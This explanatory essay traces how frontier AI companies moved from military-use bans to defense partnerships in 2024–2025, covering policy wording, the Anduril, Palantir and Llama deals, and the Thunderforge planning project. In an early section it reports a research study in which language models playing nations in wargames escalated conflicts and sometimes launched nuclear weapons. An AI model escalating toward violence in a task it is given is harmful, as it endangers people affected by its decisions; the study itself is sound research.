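# How frontier AI companies took up defense and national security work, 2024–2025

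## The bans in place before 2024, and OpenAI's change of January 2024

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. At the start of 2024, several of them barred or restricted military use of their technology. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google had dropped or narrowed those limits and made agreements with US defense agencies or their contractors. The main customer was the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a supplier can make a military abide by the supplier's own limits.

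### What a language model can do for a military

The models are mostly large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers train them on large amounts of text, and they answer written requests with more text. ChatGPT could not steer a drone or fire a missile in 2024, but it could help with the paperwork that armed forces also depend on. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*, published in January 2024, reported that a review of custom chatbots suggested US personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. The article named writing code and processing procurement orders as other likely tasks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which directly supports US combat operations, had spoken openly about using ChatGPT to help its analysts.

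Planning is a more ambitious use. In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict, according to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes a model that advises an officer from a model with authority to act. The first is decision support, meaning software that gathers, summarizes or compares information for a person who then decides. The paper considers this use likelier and safer, but warns that an officer with too much to read may come to approve the model's advice with little thought, so that in practice the model makes the decisions.

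To see how models would behave with full control, the researchers had eight copies of one model play eight invented nations for 14 turns, with 27 possible actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. They ran the test with five models, and none showed a significant move toward de-escalation during a game. In a scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 occasionally launched nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. The researchers call the work a proof of concept. Because no human took part in the decisions, it is far more relevant to delegating planning to a model than to using one for forms and summaries.

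Reliability was a problem in 2023 even for summaries, because language models produce fluent but false statements. That November, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said that most available systems "aren't yet technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

### How a usage policy binds a customer

A usage policy sets out what a company's customers may do with its models, and it binds them through their contract. In its March terms of use, for example, OpenAI (2023) forbade customers to violate its usage policies. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI looked for breaches. Automated classifiers flagged suspect requests, human reviewers checked that the classifiers worked, and OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who kept sending forbidden requests. Under its *Usage policies* (2023), OpenAI could also ask customers to change their products,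 and it could change the policies themselves.

The policy also binds only those who accept the company's terms. Gizmodo, citing a 2026 WIRED report based on unnamed sources, wrote that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service in 2023, while the military ban was in force. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year and said that Microsoft's own terms governed it. A developer has even less control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because it cannot see what users do on their own machines.

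### Project Maven and the bans that followed

The best-known fight over such limits was at Google and concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017 to identify objects in drone video with machine learning. The Intercept (2018) reported that the military had 1,100 drones and more footage than its analysts could study, and that it wanted help in targeting air strikes against the Islamic State. Google won an 18-month contract in September 2017 and worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, which kept Google's role hidden until reporters revealed it in March 2018. Executives played down the contract as worth $9 million, but The Intercept reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

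According to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018), about 4,000 employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai stating that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. More than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

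A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google renounced weapons work. He said in the same post that Google would keep working with the military in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The Pentagon had lost one supplier to staff pressure, but Maven continued, and in January 2024 Rivera and colleagues still called it the Pentagon's most prominent AI tool. Google kept its pledge until February 2025.

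By 2023 the newer language-model developers had written their own rules, and two of them went further than Google. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses, and Meta banned military use of Llama 2. Rivera and colleagues count Anthropic as a third company with a categorical ban, but the Anthropic passages they reprint don't mention the military. Those passages bar customers from designing or using weapons and from inciting violence.

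### OpenAI's wording before and after 10 January 2024

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced its usage policy with a substantially rewritten one. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes how the company sorted its prohibitions into three lists: one for every user, one for people who build on its models, and one for those who offer custom chatbots in its store. The new policy no longer contained the words "military and warfare". The table compares the two texts and applies each to three jobs that an armed force might give ChatGPT.

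| | Text before 10 January 2024 | Text from 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | Forbids "weapons development" | Gives "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm |
| Armed forces and war | Forbids "military and warfare" | No mention |
| Processing procurement forms | Forbids, on a plain reading | Allows |
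| Summarizing intelligence reports | Forbids, on a plain reading | Leaves open |
| Ranking targets for a strike | Clearly forbids | Probably forbids, without naming it |

Under the old text, whether a use was allowed depended almost entirely on who the customer was. The Intercept read the ban as ruling out any official use by the Defense Department. The only real doubt is about the procurement forms, because "military and warfare" was listed under a heading about high risk of physical harm, and a lawyer could argue that an order for boots carries no such risk. That argument is weaker for an intelligence summary, which may guide an operation, and hopeless for a list of targets.

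Under the new text, what is allowed depends on what the customer does. A supply office may process its forms because nothing in the policy prohibits it. For the intelligence unit, the purpose matters. Summarizing foreign newspapers harms nobody, but summarizing reports on one commander's movements may be the first step toward killing him. Intercepted messages raise a further difficulty because an OpenAI spokesperson told the news site Verdict that the policy also ruled out communications surveillance (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools*).

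OpenAI's policy did not clearly settle whether a customer could use its models to rank targets. The purpose of such a list is to let someone injure people and destroy property, and OpenAI's spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the policy forbade such uses to the military as to everyone else. But a ranking is decision support, in which an officer chooses from the list and another machine does the damage, so a customer could claim that the model had neither used a weapon nor hurt anyone. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

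### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI did not announce that it had removed the ban. In its changelog entry for that day, it wrote only that it had made the policy clearer and added guidance for particular services. Felix gave The Intercept the same reason, saying the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others", now that ordinary users could build their own chatbots. That principle is easier to remember than the words it replaced, but it gives a military customer less clear guidance, because the answers for two of the three jobs in the table went from fairly firm to arguable.

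The other reason was OpenAI's existing work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. The spokesperson quoted by Robson said it was "not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old wording. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described that wording as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" in remarks carried by NBC San Diego, and said many people thought it excluded work they favored. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024) adds that the company had begun talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI rewrote the rules so its Defense Department work could proceed, amid confusion over whether the old rules allowed it.

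The problem was real, as few people would want a rule that stops a company from helping to patch vulnerable software, but it called for a smaller change than the one OpenAI made. An exception for defensive cybersecurity and health care would have covered both of Makanju's examples, and Google had listed both fields as permitted military work in 2018. Felix's explanation to The Intercept also went beyond the DARPA project. Felix said the company wanted to pursue national security uses that fit its mission, and that the update gave it "the ability to have these discussions". Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, argued for this broader change in comments to Verdict, saying AI could help military leaders with budgets, strategy or non-lethal technology without harming anyone or creating new weapons.

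Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a paper with OpenAI researchers in 2022 that flagged the risk of military use. She told The Intercept that the new policy had shifted the concern from safety to legality. The old policy banned military activity outright, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law, and much weapons development and warfare is lawful. A lawful use can still be unsafe. An army may have the legal right to use a model that invents facts, but Khlaaf expected biased and inaccurate models to lead to imprecise operations and more civilian deaths. Her criticism applies best to the removal of the ban on military activity. The new policy still prohibited developing weapons, even where the law allowed it, and added a ban on using them.

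Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, criticized that remaining prohibition. She said the move from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support "operational infrastructures" so long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. She called it disingenuous to contribute to a warfighting platform and deny any part in weapons, because a weapon belongs to a larger system that includes command and control. The target list is part of such a system, since it determines where the missile is sent. Her argument is harder to apply to payroll and boots, which also keep an army in the field. Someone who fully accepts it has little reason to permit any military customer, a position close to OpenAI's old policy.

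Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, considered the timing notable, given the use of AI systems in targeting civilians in Gaza. She found the new language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. In 2023, before the change, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the explicit ban against the Pentagon, and the experiments through Microsoft suggest that the ban had a gap. Both Suchman and Myers West pointed to Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its tools.

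### From the October 2024 statement to the present policy

OpenAI went on to seek the military work that its January change allowed. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, reported on 17 October that the company increasingly wanted to sell to the armed forces. A week later the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI (2024) published a statement the same day. The statement cited the DARPA project, a bioscience partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the US Agency for International Development's use of ChatGPT to reduce administrative work. The possible future uses it listed included logistics, translation, summarization and the study of civilian harm. The first two jobs in the table fit among these uses, but target ranking is not listed. The statement also disclosed a new procedure in which OpenAI's product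 policy and national security teams assessed each proposed use against the usage policy and a list of values. In December the company announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril.

The written rules now center on that internal review. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* already barred national security or intelligence uses "without our review and approval". The current text, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, extends the requirement to law enforcement. It also forbids developing, procuring or using weapons, and automating high-stakes national security actions without human review. The policy allows OpenAI to exempt a particular partner from some of the restrictions, case by case, for an approved use and under set conditions.

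The standards for approval are in a separate document, which OpenAI introduced that July in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). There OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, decisions on the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", and uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not exclude offensive military operations as a class. Targeting uses are also "not categorically disallowed", but they call for heightened scrutiny when a system automates much of the process. In this document, human judgment means that people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints, not that a person decides on every action the system takes.

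All three jobs in the table now appear to need OpenAI's permission when the customer is a military, including the procurement forms that the 2024 text did not restrict. OpenAI can grant permission for any of the three. The company expects its decisions to form a body of precedents, which it has promised to share with its staff as far as law and security allow. It has not promised to share them with the public.

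## The agreements of November and December 2024

Between 4 November and 4 December 2024, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that their models would serve US defense agencies. All three worked through companies that already sold to the military, but their technical arrangements differed. These arrangements determined how much of its customers' work each developer could see, and therefore how far it could enforce its own rules.

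### Meta's exception to the Llama ban

Meta releases its Llama models with open weights, under a policy that users agree to follow. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". The first examples are "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to US export controls on arms. A separate item covers guns and illegal weapons, including weapon development.

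On 4 November Meta made Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense, and to the contractors that support them. Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced the decision in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and named 14 partners. They included Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which run secure cloud services for governments; the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril; the data-analysis company Palantir; and Scale AI, which supplies training data and builds applications on other companies' models.

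Meta allowed US defense work with Llama without rewriting its policy. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) described the decision as an approval, given while the policy forbade such projects. In August 2026 the Llama 3 policy on Meta's website still contained the ban and mentioned no exception. An arms maker in Brazil that downloads Llama 3 therefore agrees to the ban, although Meta has exempted Lockheed Martin from it.

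In his post, Clegg did not name any use that remained off limits to the approved users. He left responsibility for deploying AI ethically and lawfully to the countries using it. It is unclear whether the exception covered the separate item on weapon development.

The first uses ranged from aircraft maintenance to military planning. Oracle was building a tool on Llama to synthesize aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin used Llama to generate code, analyze data and improve business processes. Scale AI created Defense Llama by fine-tuning Llama 3, or training it further on specialized material. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, Defense Llama could help plan military operations and analyze an adversary's vulnerabilities. All of these uses are decision support, but analyzing an adversary's vulnerabilities is much closer to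 selecting targets than synthesizing maintenance documents is.

Meta soon extended the exception to allies. According to *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025), Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gained access in late 2024. In September 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

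Kaplan also explained that an open-weight model suits secret work because a government can download Llama, train it on classified data and run it on its own machines, so the data never has to pass through an outside AI provider. The startup EdgeRunner AI built a Llama-based model for laptops that soldiers can use offline to translate or to calculate food and water needs. US Special Operations Command adopted a Llama-based chat tool. Meta (2025) reported that the tool's users produced intelligence reports 18 times faster, but gave no figure for the reports' accuracy.

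### Why the ban did not stop Chinese military researchers

Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military were already using Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a June paper by six researchers, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The six had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 military dialogue records to create ChatBIT, which was meant to process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

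ChatBIT's capability is unknown. Its makers wrote that it outperformed some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not define performance or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most such models. The comparison is not quite fair, because fine-tuning a model that has already learned most of what it can do takes far less data than training one from scratch. In this case, Meta had paid for the initial training.

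Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorized and broke its policy. It could do little more, because Llama runs on users' own machines, where Meta cannot monitor it. RSIS (2025), a security studies institute in Singapore, noted that users can modify a released model for purposes its developer never intended, including military ones. Users can also pass copies to people who never agreed to Meta's terms, and Meta cannot disable those copies.

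Meta's remaining option is to sue, but it must first learn of a violation. Its policy gives an email address for reports. ChatBIT became known because its developers published a paper about it, which a more secretive project would not have done. Even if Meta learns of a violation, a US company has little prospect of enforcing a license against the Chinese military.

Some in Congress wanted to stop such releases. Michael McCaul, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the proposed ENFORCE Act was needed to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024). The bill could have effectively prevented American developers from releasing open-weight models, but it could not have recalled the copies already in China.

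The ban therefore restrained mainly those with a reason to respect Meta's license. It could keep Lockheed Martin from using Llama while the PLA's researchers used it anyway, which is a good argument for making the exception. But Meta would probably also never know if an approved contractor used Llama in ways it hadn't intended.

### Claude on a classified network

Anthropic kept its model weights private, so it needed another way to make its models available for work with secret data. On 7 November, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), with support from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which sets security requirements for Pentagon computing, had approved Palantir's environment at Impact Level 6, an accreditation Anthropic lacked. Systems at that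 level can hold information up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*.

The companies did not publish a diagram of how a request travels, but the parts they named suggest the order. Suppose an analyst has a 60-page secret report on a foreign shipyard and wants to know whether it mentions a launch date:

1. The analyst opens the report in AIP and types the question.
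2. AIP passes the question and the relevant text to Claude, which runs on Amazon SageMaker, an AWS service for hosting AI models.
3. Claude generates an answer, and AIP displays it.
4. The analyst checks the answer against the report and decides what to tell a superior.

All of this happens inside the accredited environment, so the report should never reach Anthropic's servers. The companies offered Claude as decision support, listing document review, finding patterns in large amounts of data and helping officials in urgent situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities".

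Anthropic had prepared the rules for such work five months earlier. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, allowed the company to sign contracts that adapted its restrictions to the missions and legal powers of certain government customers, if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate.

Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, also from June, described a set of these exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them. All other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier on Anthropic's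 scale of model risk.

Intelligence agencies needed the exception because the general policy forbade tracking people's location or communications without their consent, which foreign intelligence targets do not give. The same clause also forbade "battlefield management applications", which the June text did not exempt. An agency could therefore use Claude to assess whether troop movements pointed to an invasion, but not to direct artillery.

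Cases in between are harder to judge. Claude would summarize a commander's movements the same way for an intelligence analyst as for a strike team, so Anthropic could not tell from the summary alone whether a use was permitted.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic could read the answers. Its safety staff monitored ordinary customers' use and could slow, suspend or end a violator's access. But outsiders, including suppliers, can see into a classified network only with permission, and neither company said in November whether Anthropic had it. Palantir and the agencies were much better placed to notice a violation. The companies also did not say which contractual exceptions the agreement included, so the June text is only a guide to the agreement's terms.

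Anthropic still had more leverage than Meta because it had not publicly released its model's weights and could refuse to supply newer versions or renew an agreement. That leverage grew as agencies came to rely on Claude. By the time of the 2026 dispute over limits on its use, Claude was "extensively deployed" across the Pentagon, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

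### OpenAI, Anduril and defense against drones

Of these agreements, OpenAI's brought a company's AI technology closest to weapons. On 4 December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones, missiles and the software that connects them. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted in *The Future of Warfare* (Bownds, 2024), called it OpenAI's first partnership with a commercial weapons maker. The month before, Anduril had announced a $200 million contract to supply counter-drone systems to the US Marine Corps.

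A counter-drone system first detects an object with radar or cameras. It then identifies and tracks the object and judges whether it is a threat. If it is, the military can jam the drone electronically or send another drone to bring it down. Anduril's Lattice software links these stages by gathering data from many sensors into one picture, alerting the operator and relaying the operator's commands to other machines.

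A reporter for MIT Technology Review watched a demonstration of Anduril's Lattice system at a California test site in late November. *We saw a demo of the new AI system powering Anduril's vision* (2024) describes how a camera tower spotted a truck driving toward a base, and Lattice prompted the operator to decide whether to send a surveillance drone. After one click, the drone flew itself to the truck and followed it behind hills that blocked the tower's view. Someone got out and launched a drone, which Lattice labeled a threat. Lattice then gave the operator the option of sending an attack drone, which flew itself to the target and locked on. One person with a mouse could have run the whole operation. One more click would have sent the attack drone into the other drone, but Anduril was not allowed to bring drones down at that site.

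The demonstration took place before the partnership was public, and nothing in the account suggests that it needed OpenAI's models. Anduril's announcement said the companies would "explore" how advanced models could rapidly synthesize urgent data, reduce the burden on operators and improve their situational awareness. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI's tools would help operators "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately".

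That puts the language model mainly in the assessment stage. It might, for example, combine a radar track, a camera image and yesterday's report of a similar drone into a short warning.

The companies also planned to train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations. Public text, from which a model may have learned most of what it knows, includes few records of real drone attacks. Further training on such records could help the model distinguish, say, a hobbyist's quadcopter from an attack drone. The companies did not say what the library contained or who would control the trained model. Two days later, Anduril and Palantir announced that they would compile data from Lattice, some of it classified, for training AI models, so the supply of data would probably grow.

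### Whether drone defense fits OpenAI's weapons rule

OpenAI had stated in October that its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons", and its January 2024 policy also ruled out using weapons. Read literally, these rules are hard to reconcile with the partnership. The drones being attacked are property, and the drones that ram them are weapons. Training a model to improve a system that includes such weapons looks a lot like developing them.

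OpenAI's case for the agreement rests on its defensive purpose and the model's limited role. Shooting down an attack drone protects the people below, and usually nobody is aboard. The model would only inform the operator's decision. The companies also said that Anduril would not use OpenAI's technology in its other weapons systems.

The protective purpose makes a real difference, because a soldier who stops an incoming drone saves lives without necessarily taking any. The argument from the model's role is much weaker, because it would apply equally to a model that ranked people for an air strike. OpenAI's justification therefore depends on the distinction between defense and offense.

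The California demonstration shows how defensive and offensive uses can overlap. Before any drone was in the air, Lattice had marked a truck with a person in it as a possible threat and followed it. If the operator had an armed drone, the information that protected the base could also guide an attack on whoever launched the incoming drone. Armies also use air defenses to cover advancing troops, so a defensive system can serve an offensive operation.

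OpenAI's employees saw some of these problems immediately. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which summarizes internal messages that The Washington Post reviewed, reports that staff doubted the company could limit the technology to countering drone attacks and asked how it would prevent use against aircraft with people aboard. They had reason to ask, because Anduril's announcement focused on counter-drone systems but also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats facing US forces. One employee accused the company of playing down the significance of working with a weapons maker, and another worried about its reputation. Some employees supported the agreement.

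Management answered that democratic governments should have the best technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees replied that the United States arms authoritarian allies too. Management also repeated that the partnership covered only defensive systems, without explaining how OpenAI would enforce that limit. The companies promised "robust oversight" in their announcement but did not say who would provide it. OpenAI could review the project in advance and set terms for Anduril, but soldiers would operate the finished system.

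It is unclear what the partnership has delivered since, but the use of Lattice has spread. The US Army chose it in November 2025 to provide fire control for its counter-drone defenses, according to OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army was also testing a command platform built around Lattice, with more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Neither development shows that soldiers are using OpenAI's models. However, the shared command platform makes it harder to check a promise to keep a model within one type of system, because such a platform is meant to move information between systems.

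OpenAI's later drone work relied on a different limit. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* reported that the company had joined two defense firms competing to build voice-controlled drone swarms for the Pentagon. Two unnamed people said that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. This limit restricts the model's task but does not require the swarm to be defensive.

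### The three agreements compared

| | Meta, 4 November | Anthropic, 7 November | OpenAI, 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Llama models | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Models to be trained on Anduril's drone data |
| Technical route | Download, or hosting by contractors | Palantir's AIP, with AWS, at Impact Level 6 | Anduril's Lattice and counter-drone systems |
| Basis in policy | Exception to a ban that stayed in the text | Contractual exceptions for selected agencies | January 2024 policy, without the military ban |
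| Main stated limit | Lawful and ethical use | No weapons design or use (June 2024 terms) | Counter-drone defense only |
| Best placed to enforce it | The agency or contractor running the model | Palantir and the agency; Anthropic through its contract | Anduril and the military; OpenAI through its agreement |

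## Google's dropped pledge and the Thunderforge planning project, early 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google became the last of the four companies to loosen its limits on military work. It replaced its 2018 AI principles, published after the protests over Project Maven, with a version that no longer ruled out weapons. A month later the Pentagon announced Thunderforge, a project to use language models to help military staffs write and test war plans. Google had no announced role in Thunderforge, but the project is a good example of the work defense agencies wanted from AI companies that spring.

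### Google's principles before and after

The 2018 version of Google's *AI Principles* listed seven objectives and four "AI applications we will not pursue". The 2025 version has three broad commitments (bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress) and no list of exclusions. The table shows each exclusion beside the nearest wording in the new text.

| Google would not pursue (2018) | Nearest wording from 4 February 2025 | Change |
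|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Work whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | Slight |
| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | None | Commitment gone |
| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | None on surveillance; a general promise to promote privacy | Commitment gone |
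| Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Human oversight and due diligence to align with the same principles | A ban became a general standard |

The promise about overall harm was barely weakened, because it had always let Google weigh benefits against risks. The promise about international law and human rights is weaker, because Google once refused to build anything whose purpose violated those principles and now promises checks to keep its work in line with them. The 2018 objectives already called for human oversight, in the form of "appropriate human direction and control".

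Google's 2018 AI principles barred it from building, for example, software that steers a missile onto a vehicle, whatever the purpose. The 2025 version allows such work if Google judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks and that the work is consistent with international law, which permits a great deal of weapons development.

Google's own executives make that judgment. The company's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes senior reviewers who examine test results, safeguards and risks before deciding on a launch. People outside Google can no longer predict the answer about the missile software, as they could from the 2018 list. Google's position had come to resemble OpenAI's, with internal review in place of a public rule.

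The old list was also less firm than its heading suggested. Google had written beneath it that "this list may evolve", and no customer or government could enforce it.

### The case for defense work, and the replies

In *Responsible AI*, a post mostly about Google's annual safety report, Google senior vice president James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who leads the company's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, explained the change. They described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security", but they didn't mention weapons.

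Manyika and Hassabis also pointed out that AI had become a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones. Google's pledge covered weapons and technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, which doesn't include a general-purpose model. Google had never banned sales to armies. AI's pervasiveness would be a better reason to drop such a ban than to drop the pledge, since a company can't easily keep a widely used technology from soldiers.

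The argument that democracies should lead in AI is stronger, and leaders of the other companies have made it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should use advanced AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of its benefits in return for their support. OpenAI's management gave its staff a similar answer about the Anduril partnership.

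Much of the argument depends on what rival states are doing. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, as saying in May 2025, "We're in a race, and we'll win." It also cites a report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which found that Chinese companies were developing AI for military decisions and combat simulation and that some had already sold products to China's armed forces.

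Critics reply that each company that joins speeds up the race. How each side interprets the other's plans lends this some support. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai took the Pentagon's 2026 AI projects, which repeatedly emphasize speed and scale, as proof that the United States is determined to develop military capabilities at Silicon Valley's pace. A Chinese general could cite the Pentagon's plans for the same purpose as Paparo cites China's.

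Still, Google's pledge probably wasn't holding China back. Researchers linked to China's military had published ChatBIT, a model based on Llama, eight months before Google dropped the pledge. The pledge didn't keep the United States from using military AI either, since Project Maven continued with other suppliers after Google left. Google's return therefore offers the Pentagon a better or cheaper tool, or the same tool sooner. That may be worth having, but it is a much smaller benefit than talk of a race suggests. The race argument also has no obvious stopping point, because it counts against any limit that a rival doesn't observe.

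A second criticism is that democracies misuse AI too. After Google's change, Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International warned that AI could support surveillance and lethal systems on a vast scale. OpenAI employees had noted that the United States arms authoritarian allies. The usual answer is that courts, legislators and voters can correct a democracy's forces. That is true, and a real difference from China, but they can correct only what they find out about, and much of this work happens on classified networks.

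Manyika and Hassabis gave no reason why democratic leadership in AI required Google to give up its promises on weapons and surveillance. Those promises limited what any customer could do with Google's AI. Even if elected governments should have the best AI, Google could have supplied any democratic army with translation, logistics and cyber defense without breaking them.

Supporters also say that a company can make military AI safer by working with the military. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when he announced the Anduril partnership that it would help the national security community understand the technology and use it responsibly. The argument has some merit, because Google's engineers had no say over Maven after the company left, and the people who built a model usually know best where it fails.

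But *The Business of Military AI*, from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, observes that industry leaders are increasingly involved in policy on the purchase, testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake. A company that helps write those tests may make them stricter or easier to pass.

Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch said Google's reversal showed that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law. Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that the company had dropped its commitment without consulting its employees or the public.

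Google's pledge offered some protection. For more than six years, it gave employees a written standard to hold managers to. But it depended on Google's leaders thinking it worth keeping, and they withdrew it just as the military market for AI was growing. A law would bind every American supplier, so a careful company would not lose the contract to a careless one. Because a law would not bind China, however, people who accept the race argument tend to resist that remedy too.

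### How Thunderforge plans an operation

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced the Thunderforge planning project on 5 March 2025. DIU gave Scale AI a contract to build and test a prototype, under faster rules than those for ordinary government purchasing. Indo-Pacific Command, which is responsible for any conflict with China, and European Command were to be the first users.

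According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Scale AI leads the project and builds the AI agents, Anduril connects them to the modeling and simulation tools in its Lattice software, and Microsoft supplies language-model technology. The agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that Scale AI was also to contribute its own language models.

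Military planning is slow mainly because the information is scattered. Breaking Defense reports that staff officers spend hundreds of hours pulling data out of old, incompatible computer systems before they can analyze any of it. Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the problem, claims that a full war plan takes two years to write and is often out of date when it is printed. Smaller plans are affected too. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the US military still plans its daily air missions on a decades-old 72-hour timeline, and thinks decision-support software could shorten it.

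The DIU's call for proposals, which DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) quotes, lists the tasks it wanted AI to do. Suppose that Indo-Pacific Command has to move a brigade to an island within range of enemy missiles. The work might go like this:

1. **Gathering data.** Language models search reports and databases for what the planners need: which units are ready, what the island's port can unload in a day, which bridges can bear a tank, how much fuel is in store, and where the enemy's launchers were last seen.
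2. **Drafting courses of action.** Agents draft several ways to do the job, such as one fast convoy, many small ships over two weeks, or an airlift with the heavy equipment to follow.
3. **Simulating them.** The system plays each option out against a simulated enemy. It might estimate how many ships arrive, how late, and with what losses.
4. **Comparing them.** The system sets out the advantages, disadvantages and risks of each option for the staff.
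5. **Judging.** Officers question the results, change or reject the options, and recommend one to the commander.

Agents can also criticize a plan that people have written. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes several agents reviewing a plan from the standpoint of different military domains and flagging weaknesses the planners had missed. This is probably the safest use of the system, because a bad criticism wastes only a few minutes of an officer's time.

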